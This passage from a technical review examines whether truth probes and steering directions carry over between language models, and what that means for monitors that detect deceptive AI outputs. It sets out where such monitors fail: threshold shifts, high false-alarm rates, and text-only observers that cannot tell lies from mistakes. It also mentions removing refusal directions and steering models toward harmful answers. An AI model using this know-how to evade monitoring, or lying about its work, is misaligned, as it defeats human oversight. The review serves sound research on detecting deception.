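satisfies MC = W, so it sends every centre to the chosen target. Smith and colleagues demonstrated this by stitching a digit network to itself and training the adapter to shift every label by one, so that the network called a 7 an 8. This worked well, especially in later layers.

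An adapter trained on truth labels has to match only two clusters, so its task is easier than that of an adapter trained on ten digits. It could make B label every true statement false, or label every sentence about a city true. Success would show only that A separates the two groups of statements and that B's later layers can produce both answers. The control with random weights does not catch this problem, because an untrained network doesn't sort its inputs into the right clusters.

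Smith and colleagues also point out that a failed stitch is ambiguous, because either no suitable linear adapter exists or training didn't find one. They question whether a better score indicates a better representation, since a network stitched to itself became more accurate than the original.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) proposes a stricter test than ordinary stitching for image networks. The test starts with random noise and adjusts it until A's early layers represent it almost exactly as they represent a real photograph. The adapter is trained on these artificial images, with B's responses to them as the target, and the stitched network is then tested on real photographs. If B relies on something that A ignores, B will respond differently to the artificial image and the photograph. The adapter then learns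 from misleading targets, and the stitched network does badly on real photographs. The test revealed differences that ordinary stitching had missed between networks trained on different visual cues.

In a similar test for truth, researchers could look for pairs of texts that one language model represents alike and check whether another treats them as equally true. Such pairs would be harder to construct than artificial images, because words cannot change by tiny amounts.

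Maps fitted to neutral text avoid the relabelling problem because they have to predict B's actual activations. Carrying individual directions through these maps is therefore a better test.

### Carrying directions within a family

Chen and colleagues also used their maps to transfer probes and steering vectors between models. On eight classification tasks, probes transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M were about as accurate as the larger model's own probes. In Gemma, vectors that change the language of a response transferred better for more common languages, while steering the model to follow formatting instructions worked less well. Their main experiments did not test truthfulness or honesty.

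One study tested which kinds of direction transfer between two GPT-2 models, using sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Another language model rewrote sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. A direction counted as structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and as semantic otherwise. The study compared how much each direction contributed to predicting the next token before and after transfer. The contributions of structural directions matched fairly consistently, while those of semantic directions tended to match either very well or hardly at all. Whether a statement is true depends on its content, so a truth direction would probably be semantic, and this result gives no good reason to expect it to match well rather than hardly at all.

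A direction transferred to another model can also keep its old role and gain a new one. Chen and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 small that switches off an attention head. When they transferred it to GPT-2 medium, it switched off a head there too, but it also switched attention on elsewhere in the model. They could not explain the second effect.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) focused on steering a large model with a smaller one. They fitted an affine map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of text. To get a refusal vector, they took the mean difference between the activations for 128 ordinary instructions and 128 harmful requests. Across a range of strengths, the vector mapped from the smaller model changed how often the larger model gave harmful answers about as much as the larger model's own vector did, although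 each data point was an average over only 15 responses.

They also transferred vectors for multiple-choice tasks. In one, the model had to say whether it would claim that working in secret would help it reach its goals better. At each steering strength, they measured the correlation between the large model's preferences under the transferred vector and its preferences under its own vector. The correlation was high on most tasks.

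High correlations could arise even if the two vectors did unrelated things. Let m_i be the model's unsteered preference on question i, and let c_i and o_i be the changes caused by the carried vector and the model's own. The correlation is between m_i + c_i and m_i + o_i. If the variance of m_i across questions is nine times that of each change, and all three are independent, the correlation is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Subtracting m_i from both before correlating them would remove this effect. Bello and colleagues also found that the two sets of preferences differed little in absolute terms, but they would also differ little if neither vector had much effect.

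Their formula for transferring a vector also adds the map's constant shift, which should cancel for a steering vector. As written, it gives every transferred vector the same extra component, whatever the behaviour. Apart from refusal, the behaviours they single out are writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and answering in French, none of which involves truthfulness.

### Hallucination and sycophancy across families

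Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested eleven concepts, including two related to truthfulness, hallucination and sycophancy. They defined hallucination as giving an inaccurate or made-up answer, and sycophancy as putting the user's beliefs before accuracy. They transferred steering vectors between Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B using linear maps fitted by least squares.

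In the main results, steering vectors carried over from another model worked about as well as the receiving model's own. Qwen2 chose the hallucinated option with a probability of 52.1 percent when unsteered, 62.2 percent with its own vector, and 62.2 and 62.0 percent with vectors from the two Llama models.

Such close agreement is what this method would produce whatever the models had in common, because Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same texts from which they had extracted the steering vector. No concept had more than 1,000 pairs of texts, or 2,000 texts in all, while the activations of these models have at least 3,584 entries. Let H_A and H_B be the two models' activations, with one row per text. When there are fewer texts than entries, least squares will usually find a matrix T for which H_A T = H_B exactly. For hallucination and sycophancy, the steering vector is a mean difference,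 which is a weighted sum of the rows, v_A = wᵀH_A. Therefore

v_A T = wᵀH_A T = wᵀH_B = v_B.

The carried vector is the receiving model's own vector. The small differences in the published results could come from rounding or other details of the computation.

The same problem affects their finding that a weak model can steer a strong one. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B made at most 54 percent of that model's own answers harmful. When transferred to Qwen2-7B, it made 86 or 88 percent of the larger model's answers harmful (the paper gives both figures), compared with 88 percent for the larger model's own vector. But the map was again fitted on the harmfulness examples, so the transferred vector would be a weighted sum of the larger model's own activations.

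In a more informative test, Huang and colleagues fitted the map on texts for one concept and used it to transfer another concept's vector. The table gives the results for hallucination. "Choice" is the probability of the hallucinated option. "Score" is GPT-4o mini's rating of free answers, from 0 for accurate to 10 for completely made up.

| From → to | Choice: unsteered | Choice: own vector | Choice: carried | Score: unsteered | Score: own vector | Score: carried |
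|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama-2 | 81% | 90% | 90% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1 → Llama-2 | 81% | 90% | 87% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama-2 → Qwen2 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1 → Qwen2 | 52% | 62% | 51% | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama-2 → Llama-3.1 | 33% | 33% | 34% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2 → Llama-3.1 | 33% | 33% | 44% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

On multiple-choice questions, the carried vector clearly increased hallucination in four of the six pairs. In free answers, it did so only in Qwen2, where its effect was a little over half that of Qwen2's own vector. Each concept had only 50 test questions, so the smaller differences may be noise. A hallucination vector might work by making a model more willing to invent an answer, without changing how it represents the truth of a statement.

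The sycophancy results are even less informative. Llama-2's own vector raised the probability of the sycophantic option only from 69.2 to 70.1 percent, so a carried vector could match it with almost no effect. The harmfulness results are clearer because the models' own vectors had large effects, making 88 to 100 percent of answers harmful. Vectors carried with a map from another concept made 32 to 94 percent harmful.

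Oozeer and colleagues studied steering between models at about the same time, mainly with a nonlinear map. Bello and colleagues say that Oozeer's group fitted its maps on the data used to derive the steering vectors and got mixed or negative results with affine maps.

The best direct evidence on truthfulness remains Sadeghi and Becker's partly successful transfer of steering directions, because they fitted their maps on neutral text. Nyoma's deception direction could not provide a comparable test because it produced story-like answers instead of lies even in the model it came from.

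### Directions defined by their effect on words

Instead of finding a direction with a probe and then checking its effect, a researcher can define directions by their effects. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow did this for individual words. Let u_t be the readout vector for token t (its row of the readout matrix), and let J_ℓ be the average rate at which the final activations change when the activation at layer ℓ changes. Then

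v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t

is the direction at layer ℓ that most increases the score of token t. Adding a small vector δ at that layer raises the score by about v_t·δ, up to scale.

They computed these directions for 1,456 words in 23 base models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, the average debiased CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. With the word labels shuffled, it was 0.002.

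Much of this agreement comes from the readout vectors, which alone gave a CKA of 0.64. When Murphy and Brostow kept the trained readout vectors but gave the layers random weights, CKA was 0.57, so training the layers adds to the agreement. Word co-occurrence explains only a little of the agreement, since CKA was still 0.72 after they removed the part that co-occurrence statistics could predict.

They then tested whether the matched directions have the same effects. For 56 pairings of models, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. Steering a model towards "dog" should also promote "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared the side effects of the rotated direction with those of the receiving model's own direction on 2,499 other words. The correlation was 0.78 at middle depth and 0.72 in late layers.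 With an unrestricted linear map instead of a rotation, it was 0.85 and 0.78.

The rotation's correlation was 92 percent of the linear map's at both depths. That figure compares the two maps and does not mean that the rotated direction had 92 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. The correlations also measure the pattern of side effects, not their size.

This is strong evidence that models from different families share directions that do similar work, but the main experiments concern words and object classes, not truthfulness. Truth has no single output word. A model that judges a statement to be true should answer "yes" to "Is this correct?" and "no" to "Is this wrong?". Suppose that moving along a truth direction g raises the score of "yes" by 1 in the first context and lowers it by 1 in the second. If the two contexts are equally common, averaging over them gives

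v_yes·g = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

The truth direction is perpendicular to the directions for "yes" and "no", even though truth determines every answer to these questions. Murphy and Brostow computed their word directions by averaging over Wikipedia passages, which contain few such questions, so these directions may be weak evidence of how a model uses truth when someone asks about it.

The direction for the word "true" makes a model more likely to write "true" whether or not that is the right answer, so it can't substitute for a direction that represents whether a statement is true. Two models could match closely on the word direction while representing the truth of statements differently. The rotation might still map truth directions correctly, but it was fitted to match word directions, and its success with those doesn't guarantee that it works for truth.

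Sadeghi and Becker's steering measure avoids this problem because it compares the likelihood of whole correct and incorrect answers instead of relying on one word. A further test would be to steer the receiving model with a carried direction and ask it both "Is this correct?" and "Is this wrong?". A direction that promotes agreement would make "yes" more likely for both questions, while a truth direction should make "yes" more likely for one and less likely for the other.

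## How family, size and training data affect similarity

Two models might share a truth direction because their developers started from the same base model, because both were trained on much the same text, or because predicting text well requires that direction. We should expect models with separate origins and data to have matching directions only if prediction requires them.

### Why models might converge

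Huh and colleagues give three arguments for expecting models' representations to converge. First, fewer representations suit a thousand tasks than suit ten, so models that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Second, if a training objective has a best representation, larger models are more likely to reach it, while small models may each find a different approximation. Third, they argue that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, and more so as they grow, which would stop large models from fitting the same data in many complicated ways.

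They then work out what the common representation might be in an idealised world made up of separate events. A model observes these events, for example as images or sentences, and learns which observations tend to occur close together. For one family of training objectives, the best representation f satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a | b) / P(a) ) + c,

where P(a | b) is the probability of observation a near observation b, P(a) is its overall probability and c is a constant. The right-hand side depends only on how often things occur together. Any two models that reach this optimum therefore have the same dot products up to a constant, so after centring, a rotation or reflection takes one to the other.

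This derivation assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one event, though Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and captions leave information out. False sentences pose a more basic problem because they describe no event. We could count the writing of the sentence as the event, but then the shared representation would reflect what people write, including the errors they repeat.

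*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) makes a separate argument based on the models' outputs. If two models use a readout matrix, as transformers do, and give exactly the same next-token probabilities for every text, then an invertible linear map connects the parts of their final activations that affect those probabilities. The remaining parts can differ in any way. Lee and Kondor's argument for linear maps is similar, but this one also covers models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions.

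One consequence is that certain linear probes work either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. Let h(s) be the final activation for a text s, and let q be a question about the text, such as "Is the text written in English?" The probe consists of weights w and a constant b for which

w·h(s) + b = log( p("yes" | s, q) / p("no" | s, q) )

holds for every s. The left side uses only the text, before anyone has asked the question, and the right side is the model's preference for "yes" afterwards. If such a probe exists in one model, and uses only the parts of the activation that affect the output, it exists in the others too.

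If q is "Is this statement true?", the theorem describes something very like a truth probe. But the probe predicts the model's answer, so a misconception that all the models answer "yes" to would get a high score in all of them.

The theorem also requires the output probabilities to match exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have almost the same probabilities and still have entirely dissimilar representations. It measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each token's difference in log probability by the token's probability. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, their log probabilities differ by 6.9. That difference could require quite different activations, but it adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence. The paper proposes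 a stricter distance under which close models have similar representations. On artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

Real language models differ in their outputs and usually in their vocabularies, and the theorem, like Lee and Kondor's argument, covers only the final layer. The theorem therefore makes a linear correspondence between models plausible but does not guarantee one.

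### Truth or common opinion

None of these arguments is specific to truth. Information about whether a claim is true helps a model predict text, but information about whether people commonly make the claim may help more. Suppose the popular view is correct on 95 percent of topics, and writers state it 90 percent of the time whether or not it is correct. A model that represents the popular view will predict what a writer says with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 86 percent for a model that represents only the truth (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). In this example, also representing the truth would not improve the first model's predictions. It would improve them only where the text depends on the facts in some other way, as in laboratory results or program output.

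Shared training data would lead different models to learn the same feature, whether it represents truth or conventional opinion. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed that models learn to represent truth because true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and this mechanism would also produce either feature in different models. Models could learn to represent conventional opinion this way if some documents keep to accepted views and others to fringe ones. A direction that matches across model families might therefore represent truth, conventional opinion or a mixture of the two.

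Most truth datasets cannot separate truth from common belief, because they test facts that hardly anyone disputes, such as which country Paris is in. TruthfulQA is more useful because its false answers are often popular misconceptions. The probes that Sadeghi and Becker transferred between models did well on it, so they can't simply be rating popular claims as true. They could still be tracking what reliable sources say, since the people who wrote the reference answers relied on such sources.

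Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared the truth direction with a direction for what people believed in the past. For each of 15 historical characters, they wrote false claims that people of the time believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and false claims on the same topics that those people would have rejected. The direction separating the two kinds of claim had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction. This suggests that truth probes do not measure whether people in the past believed a claim, although the ordinary cosine is an imperfect guide to how two probes behave.

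The result doesn't rule out that the probes track present-day consensus, because modern texts describe the aether as a mistake. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. A better test would use statements whose truth nobody has written down, such as the results of long sums. Poulis and colleagues found that probes did poorly on similar statements, which require counting the cities in a list. The probes may have failed there because they track consensus, or because the models hadn't done the counting.

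### Models built from the same base

The closest matches between truth directions come from models that share a base. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Llama and Mistral families with versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. They trained mean-difference probes on five sets of true and false statements and tested them on a sixth. They then applied the base model's probe to the other versions without any map. The table gives accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B.

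| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct model's own probe | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 81% | 95% | 96% |
| Spanish translations | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| Inventors | 93% | 89% | 92% |
| Classes of animal | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Chemical symbols | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| Miscellaneous facts | 77% | 82% | 81% |

On the instruct model, the base model's probe averaged 93.2 percent accuracy and the instruct model's own probe 92.7 percent. Du and colleagues also steered the instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" by adding each direction to its activations. On average, the base direction produced 78 percent of the largest possible change and the instruct model's own direction 76 percent.

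These directions may partly represent the answer the model is about to give. Every prompt included four worked examples ending in "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the probes read the last token before the model's own answer. A direction that only promotes the word "TRUE" would do well on both tests. Asking the models to label false statements "TRUE" would distinguish a representation of truth from a representation of the upcoming answer.

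Some directions do not survive further training. Du and colleagues also extracted directions for refusing harmful requests. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 percent, while removing the direction extracted from the base model left them at 95 percent. The base model had refused only 21 percent, so later training must have produced much of the instruct model's refusal behaviour. The instruct model's ability to tell true statements from false ones was mostly present in the base model.

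No map is necessary between such models because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them little. *The Truth Stays in the Family* measured the average difference between models' attention-head weights. It was about 0.03 between Vicuna-7B and two of its descendants that also process images, and about 1.01 between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B. The similarity among related models is therefore inherited from the base model, and is no reason to expect separately trained models to learn the same direction.

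The same study rated every attention head by how accurately a probe on its output could tell faithful answers from hallucinated ones, then correlated these ratings across models. The correlations between base models and their multimodal descendants ranged from 0.77 to 0.98, but fell to between 0.51 and 0.64 when the two models' probes used different datasets. The correlations between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B were only 0.04 to 0.08. In a separate test, rotating Vicuna's probes to match Mistral's raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31.

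The low correlation between Vicuna and Mistral is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems. The study matches heads by layer and number, but there is no reason to expect the fifth head in one of Vicuna's layers to correspond to the fifth head in Mistral's. Two models with the same heads in a different order could score near zero. The rotation changes the coordinates within each head's output but doesn't reorder the heads, so 0.31 may be too low. It may also be too high, because the study fitted the rotation to the truth probes themselves.

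These ratings also measure faithfulness to a given context, which can differ from truth. One dataset pairs pictures with text that misdescribes them. The language models see only the text, so their answers count as truthful if they agree with it. Amplifying the highly rated heads also had little effect on factual accuracy. With ratings from the base model, LLaMA2-7B-Chat's truthfulness on TruthfulQA, which supplies no context, rose only from 56.4 to 56.9 percent.

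### Further training that moves the direction

Some kinds of fine-tuning change the truth direction considerably. Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Their main examples were models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. They trained one truth probe before this fine-tuning and another after it, then computed the cosine similarity between the two.

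They did the same for two ways of giving Llama-3.3-70B a historical persona. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 questions answered in character. Character training was more intensive and also taught the model to describe itself as the character.

| Model | Further training | Layer | Cosine between old and new truth directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Emergent misalignment | 32 | 0.35 |
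| Qwen3-8B | Emergent misalignment | 24 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Emergent misalignment | 56 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Character training | 56 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Persona fine-tuning | 56 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Persona fine-tuning | 30 | 0.97 |

Sturgeon and colleagues contrast a similarity of 0.58 after emergent misalignment with 0.97 after persona fine-tuning, but the two figures come from different layers. At layer 56, the similarity after persona fine-tuning is 0.82, so the contrast is smaller. Character training rotated Llama's direction more than emergent misalignment did, so a large rotation isn't specific to misalignment.

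An old probe can also keep working despite a low cosine. Sturgeon and colleagues scored false statements on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. After the misalignment training, scores for statements denying historical atrocities rose by between 0.48 and 0.53 on the old probes, more than the rise of between 0.16 and 0.41 on the new ones. Scores for ordinary false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of Germany", rose by at most 0.11 on the new probes.

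A shared base model is therefore a good guide to similarity only when later training has been mild. A cosine of 0.35 is compatible with either a small or a large drop in the old probe's AUROC, so we would need to measure that AUROC on ordinary true and false statements after the training to know how much the rotation matters in practice.

### Size

If the capacity argument is right, larger models should be more alike. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, examined this for concepts in general, using ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on about 26,000 exam questions and rotated the smaller models' activations to fit those of the largest. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the largest model and counted how many became active in each smaller one. Fewer than 5 percent became active in models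 with up to 160 million parameters, but about 95 percent did at 410 million, and the share stayed high in the larger models.

The jump may come partly from the method. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest feature for each question, and a rotation can't remove a constant difference between two models' activations. Such a difference could make the same few features the strongest for every question. The measure also varies widely within a single model. During the largest model's training, the share of active features fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000. Once nearly every feature is active, the measure can't detect further increases in similarity.

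The features represent topics, such as applications of Newton's laws, so they are weak evidence of how models represent truth. Bakker and Louizos's truth probes transferred well from the smallest of three Llama models to the larger ones, but not in the other direction.

Transfer could also improve with size without any change in how well the directions match, because larger models know more facts. Suppose a model knows whether each statement is true with probability k. Along its truth direction, true statements that it knows score 1, false ones that it knows score −1, and all others score 0. A perfectly carried probe then ranks any true statement above any false one, except that the two tie when the model knows neither. So

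AUROC = 1 − (1 − k)² / 2.

If k rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the AUROC rises from 0.875 to 0.995, even though the match is perfect at both values. The receiving model's own probe would improve by the same amount, so a study of size should compare the carried probe with the receiving model's own.

Such a study would also need models of several sizes from at least two families, with the training data fixed within each family. The truth-transfer experiments described so far don't have this design, so they don't show whether transfer between families rises steadily with size.

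### Training data

Developers often train their models on the same sources. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. To test whether shared data makes models more alike, they trained pairs of small networks on datasets that had anywhere from none to all of their examples in common. CKA generally rose with the overlap, both for image classifiers and for small language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. It also rose when they measured it on data unlike the training set.

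In another experiment, pairs of networks trained on the same images were less similar when one learned to name shapes and the other digits than when both learned to name the shape, digit and colour together. Similarity therefore depends on what a network has to predict as well as on what it sees. Language models all learn to predict the next token, which may explain part of their similarity. However, the number of possible labels also grew, from about ten to 800, as the tasks became more alike. Learning finer distinctions might have made the networks more similar even if their labels had still differed.

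Li and colleagues caution that their networks are small and that the networks in each pair share an architecture, so the results may not apply to large commercial models. Even in their "no overlap" condition, both datasets come from the same source, so they can still be similar. Two halves of Shakespeare, for example, have much the same vocabulary and style even though they share no lines.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compares models that each learned from a single language. Its main experiments use nine small models with the same architecture but different vocabularies and training texts. At most 0.1 percent of the non-English training text was English. When the models processed translations of the same sentences, their CKA averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were paired at random. Similarity rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes,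 even between models of equal size. It was also higher for related languages (0.82 for English and German) than for distant ones (0.64 for Chinese and Arabic), so some of the similarity probably reflects shared grammar and vocabulary.

The study then tested whether one model could use facts from another. It fitted a rotation on several thousand translated sentences. It gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and took the activation at "France". It rotated this activation and substituted it into a prompt about another country's capital, for example in German, replacing the activation at that country's name. The substitution counted as a success if it made the German word for Paris more likely.

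Across five target languages, this succeeded in 66 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 76 to 98 percent for activations from the receiving model itself and about half for random activations. The paper describes successes as flipping the model's prediction, but it counts any case where the new answer becomes more likely, even if the old answer is still ahead. Replacing the original country with any other country might also make every other capital more likely. Using a third country's rotated activation instead would show how much of the effect is specific to France.

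The results make it unlikely that models need shared training text to represent facts in compatible ways. But the substitution changes which country the model completes a sentence about, which is different from changing whether it represents a statement as true. Texts in different languages also describe much the same world and repeat many of the same beliefs, so this design does not separate truth from consensus. Researchers could separate the two better by testing claims that speakers of one language widely believe and speakers of another reject. If truth directions matched between two single-language models, a probe trained on the model whose training text mostly rejects such a claim should still rate it as false when applied to the model whose training text mostly accepts it.

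## What this means for a monitor that works on any model

One monitor can work on many models even if they do not all represent truth in the same way. The monitor's design determines how much the models must have in common and how much work each new model requires.

| Design | What the models must share | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe with anchors | A truth direction at matching angles to the reference texts | One pass over a few hundred unlabelled texts |
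| Frozen probe with a fitted map | A truth direction that the map carries over | Several thousand unlabelled texts and a map for each pair of models |
| Shared detector with adapters | Signs of error that a linear adapter can line up | Labelled answers from the new model, to train its adapter |
| Observer that reads the text | Nothing | No setup, only a check of its accuracy |

### Monitors that read the model's own activations

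A frozen probe needs no truth labels from the new model, so a developer could build it on open models and public data and give it to someone whose model and data are private. Bakker and Louizos tested this by changing the model and the dataset together. Their anchored probes for the correct option averaged an AUROC of 0.861 across trivia datasets, compared with 0.870 when only the dataset changed. Probes for unsafe responses did much worse in one direction of transfer between datasets. After training on BeaverTails, a set of prompts for testing safety, they had an AUROC of 0.651 on another model's replies to the real user requests in Toxic-chat.

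A shared detector with adapters requires fewer assumptions about the models but needs labels from each one. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2025) presents such a detector, called ACT-ViT. It records the activations at every layer and token of an answer and condenses them into a grid of 8 layers by 100 tokens. Each model has its own adapter, a single matrix that converts every activation in the grid to a common length. A shared network, of a type designed for images, then uses the grid to predict whether the answer is correct.

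The shared network was trained on two of three models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and frozen, and then only an adapter was trained for the third. This beat the best ordinary probe trained on the third model in 13 of 15 tests. Its AUROC averaged 0.847, compared with 0.826 for the ordinary probes. The same design trained from scratch on the new model's answers averaged 0.844, so reusing the network did not lower the AUROC. But it saved few labels, because each adapter was trained on labelled answers from the new model. In a separate test, a detector trained on 1,000 labelled answers beat an ordinary probe trained on 10,000, but that detector had already learned from the same model's answers to other datasets.

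Bar-Shalom and colleagues conclude that different models share the signal for errors. But Smith and colleagues showed with stitching that an adapter trained on labels can join networks that have little in common. A useful control would be to freeze a network trained to detect something unrelated, such as the language of the answer, and train adapters for correctness on top of it. If that worked equally well, the shared network would be contributing nothing specific to detecting errors.

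Some of the score may also come from recognising hard questions. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) retested ACT-ViT on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to TruthfulQA. The AUROC was 0.854 across all answers but 0.785 when the test compared only answers to the same question.

### Monitors that read only the text

A probe on a separate observer model can judge any writer's finished responses, even if the writer's activations are inaccessible.

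Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Probes trained on one model also detected inventions in other models' responses, which Obeso and colleagues take as a sign that the probes capture fundamental patterns of hallucination. A simpler explanation is that the model reading the response fails to recognise an invented name, whichever model wrote it. The probe would then work even if the two models had no representations in common.

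They also found that labelled responses from one model could be used to train probes on other models, so expensive labels can be reused. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels using web search, and a human checker agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50. When they planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 80.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged details. Every probe trained on these labels could learn the same mistakes.

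Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, compared detectors built on four models, Gemma-3-12B and three sizes of Qwen3. Each detector inserts a few learned vectors into a frozen model's input and applies a linear probe to the resulting activation. They trained each detector on its own model's answers to trivia questions, then tested it on answers from the other models. Detectors generally did best on their own model's answers, but the best detector for any given model's answers was typically the one built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Detectors may do better on their own model's answers because they have access to the internal state of the model that wrote them, or just because they were trained on that model's style. Training every detector on answers from all the models would help to separate these explanations.

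Changing the subject was hard for the detector even when the same model was both writer and detector. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a detector on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medicine) and tested it on the third. It scored between 0.52 and 0.63.

*Grounding Probes* tests whether observers can detect if a supplied source supports a response. Probes on four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters scored 0.879 to 0.894 on responses from six writers, and leaving a writer out of the training data lowered scores by only about 0.02. Asking the same observers directly whether anything in the response was unsupported scored 0.418 to 0.728, so their activations contained information that was missing from their answers. The observer's size made little difference here, perhaps because the source supplied the evidence, whereas trivia requires the observer to know the facts. These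 probes measure only whether the source supports a response, not whether the response is true.

### What an observer cannot see

An observer can judge whether a claim is true if it has learned the relevant facts or they are in the text, but it can't detect whether the writer believed the claim. Suppose two models both write "The capital of Australia is Sydney", one by mistake and the other as a lie. An observer that has learned that the capital is Canberra can flag both sentences as false. But it reads the same text both times, so its activations and score are the same. On pairs like this, every observer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for detecting lies.

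Private information creates a further problem for an observer that sees only the reply. In Jayabahu's game, only the writer knows the secret bit, so the observer can't tell whether the reply is false. The same applies when a model misreports what it did during a task, unless the observer also sees a record of the task. Without that information, the observer can at best estimate how often writers who produce such a text are lying. A probe on the writer's activations could in principle do better, which is the main reason to do the extra work of transferring a probe between models.

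### What AUROC hides

AUROC averages over every threshold, but a monitor uses a single threshold, usually one that gives few false alarms. Bakker and Louizos therefore also report recall, the share of positive cases that a probe catches, with the threshold set to flag 10 percent of negative cases. The table compares each model's own anchored probe with one transferred from the source model whose probe did best on the other source models. On the two safety tests, the positive cases are unsafe responses. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they are correct solutions, so a false alarm means accepting a wrong solution.

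| Test | Own AUROC | Carried AUROC | Own recall | Carried recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| MATH-500 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 49.1% | 38.7% |

A 0.04 drop in AUROC comes with a drop of 10 to 13 percentage points in recall. On two-option TruthfulQA, probes transferred from another model had an average recall of 37.4 percent. Choosing the best source model in advance lowered average recall to 34.0 percent, although it slightly raised the AUROC.

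The recall figures for unsafe responses are based on few cases. Each BeaverTails test set had 200 responses per model, and only about 2 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's responses, or about four, were unsafe. Missing one more would lower recall for that model by about 25 points.

These figures also assume that the designer can find the threshold that gives 10 percent false alarms on the new model. Suppose a probe catches 70 percent of deceptive outputs at that threshold, and its scores for honest and deceptive outputs are normally distributed with the same spread. If every score is one standard deviation higher on the new model, the old threshold gives 39 percent false alarms. If every score is one standard deviation lower, the probe catches 32 percent of deceptive outputs. The AUROC stays at 0.90 in both cases.

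Even with the right threshold, most alarms are wrong when deception is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of outputs are deceptive, and the monitor has 70 percent recall and 10 percent false alarms. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are deceptive and the monitor catches 70 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 70 of the 1,060 alarms are right:

0.01 × 0.7 / (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 6.6 percent.

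Such a monitor can still help select outputs for review, since a flagged output is nearly seven times as likely to be deceptive as a random one. But blocking every flagged output would mostly block honest ones.

A higher threshold makes the alarms more reliable but misses more deception. Under the same assumption about the scores, if the threshold were raised until half of the alarms were right, this probe would catch about 10 percent of deceptive outputs, while a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 would catch about 55 percent. Those two AUROCs are typical of a carried truth probe and a model's own probe in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, so a small drop in AUROC could remove most of the useful detections. The exact figures depend on the extremes of the score distributions, where real scores may not follow a normal distribution.

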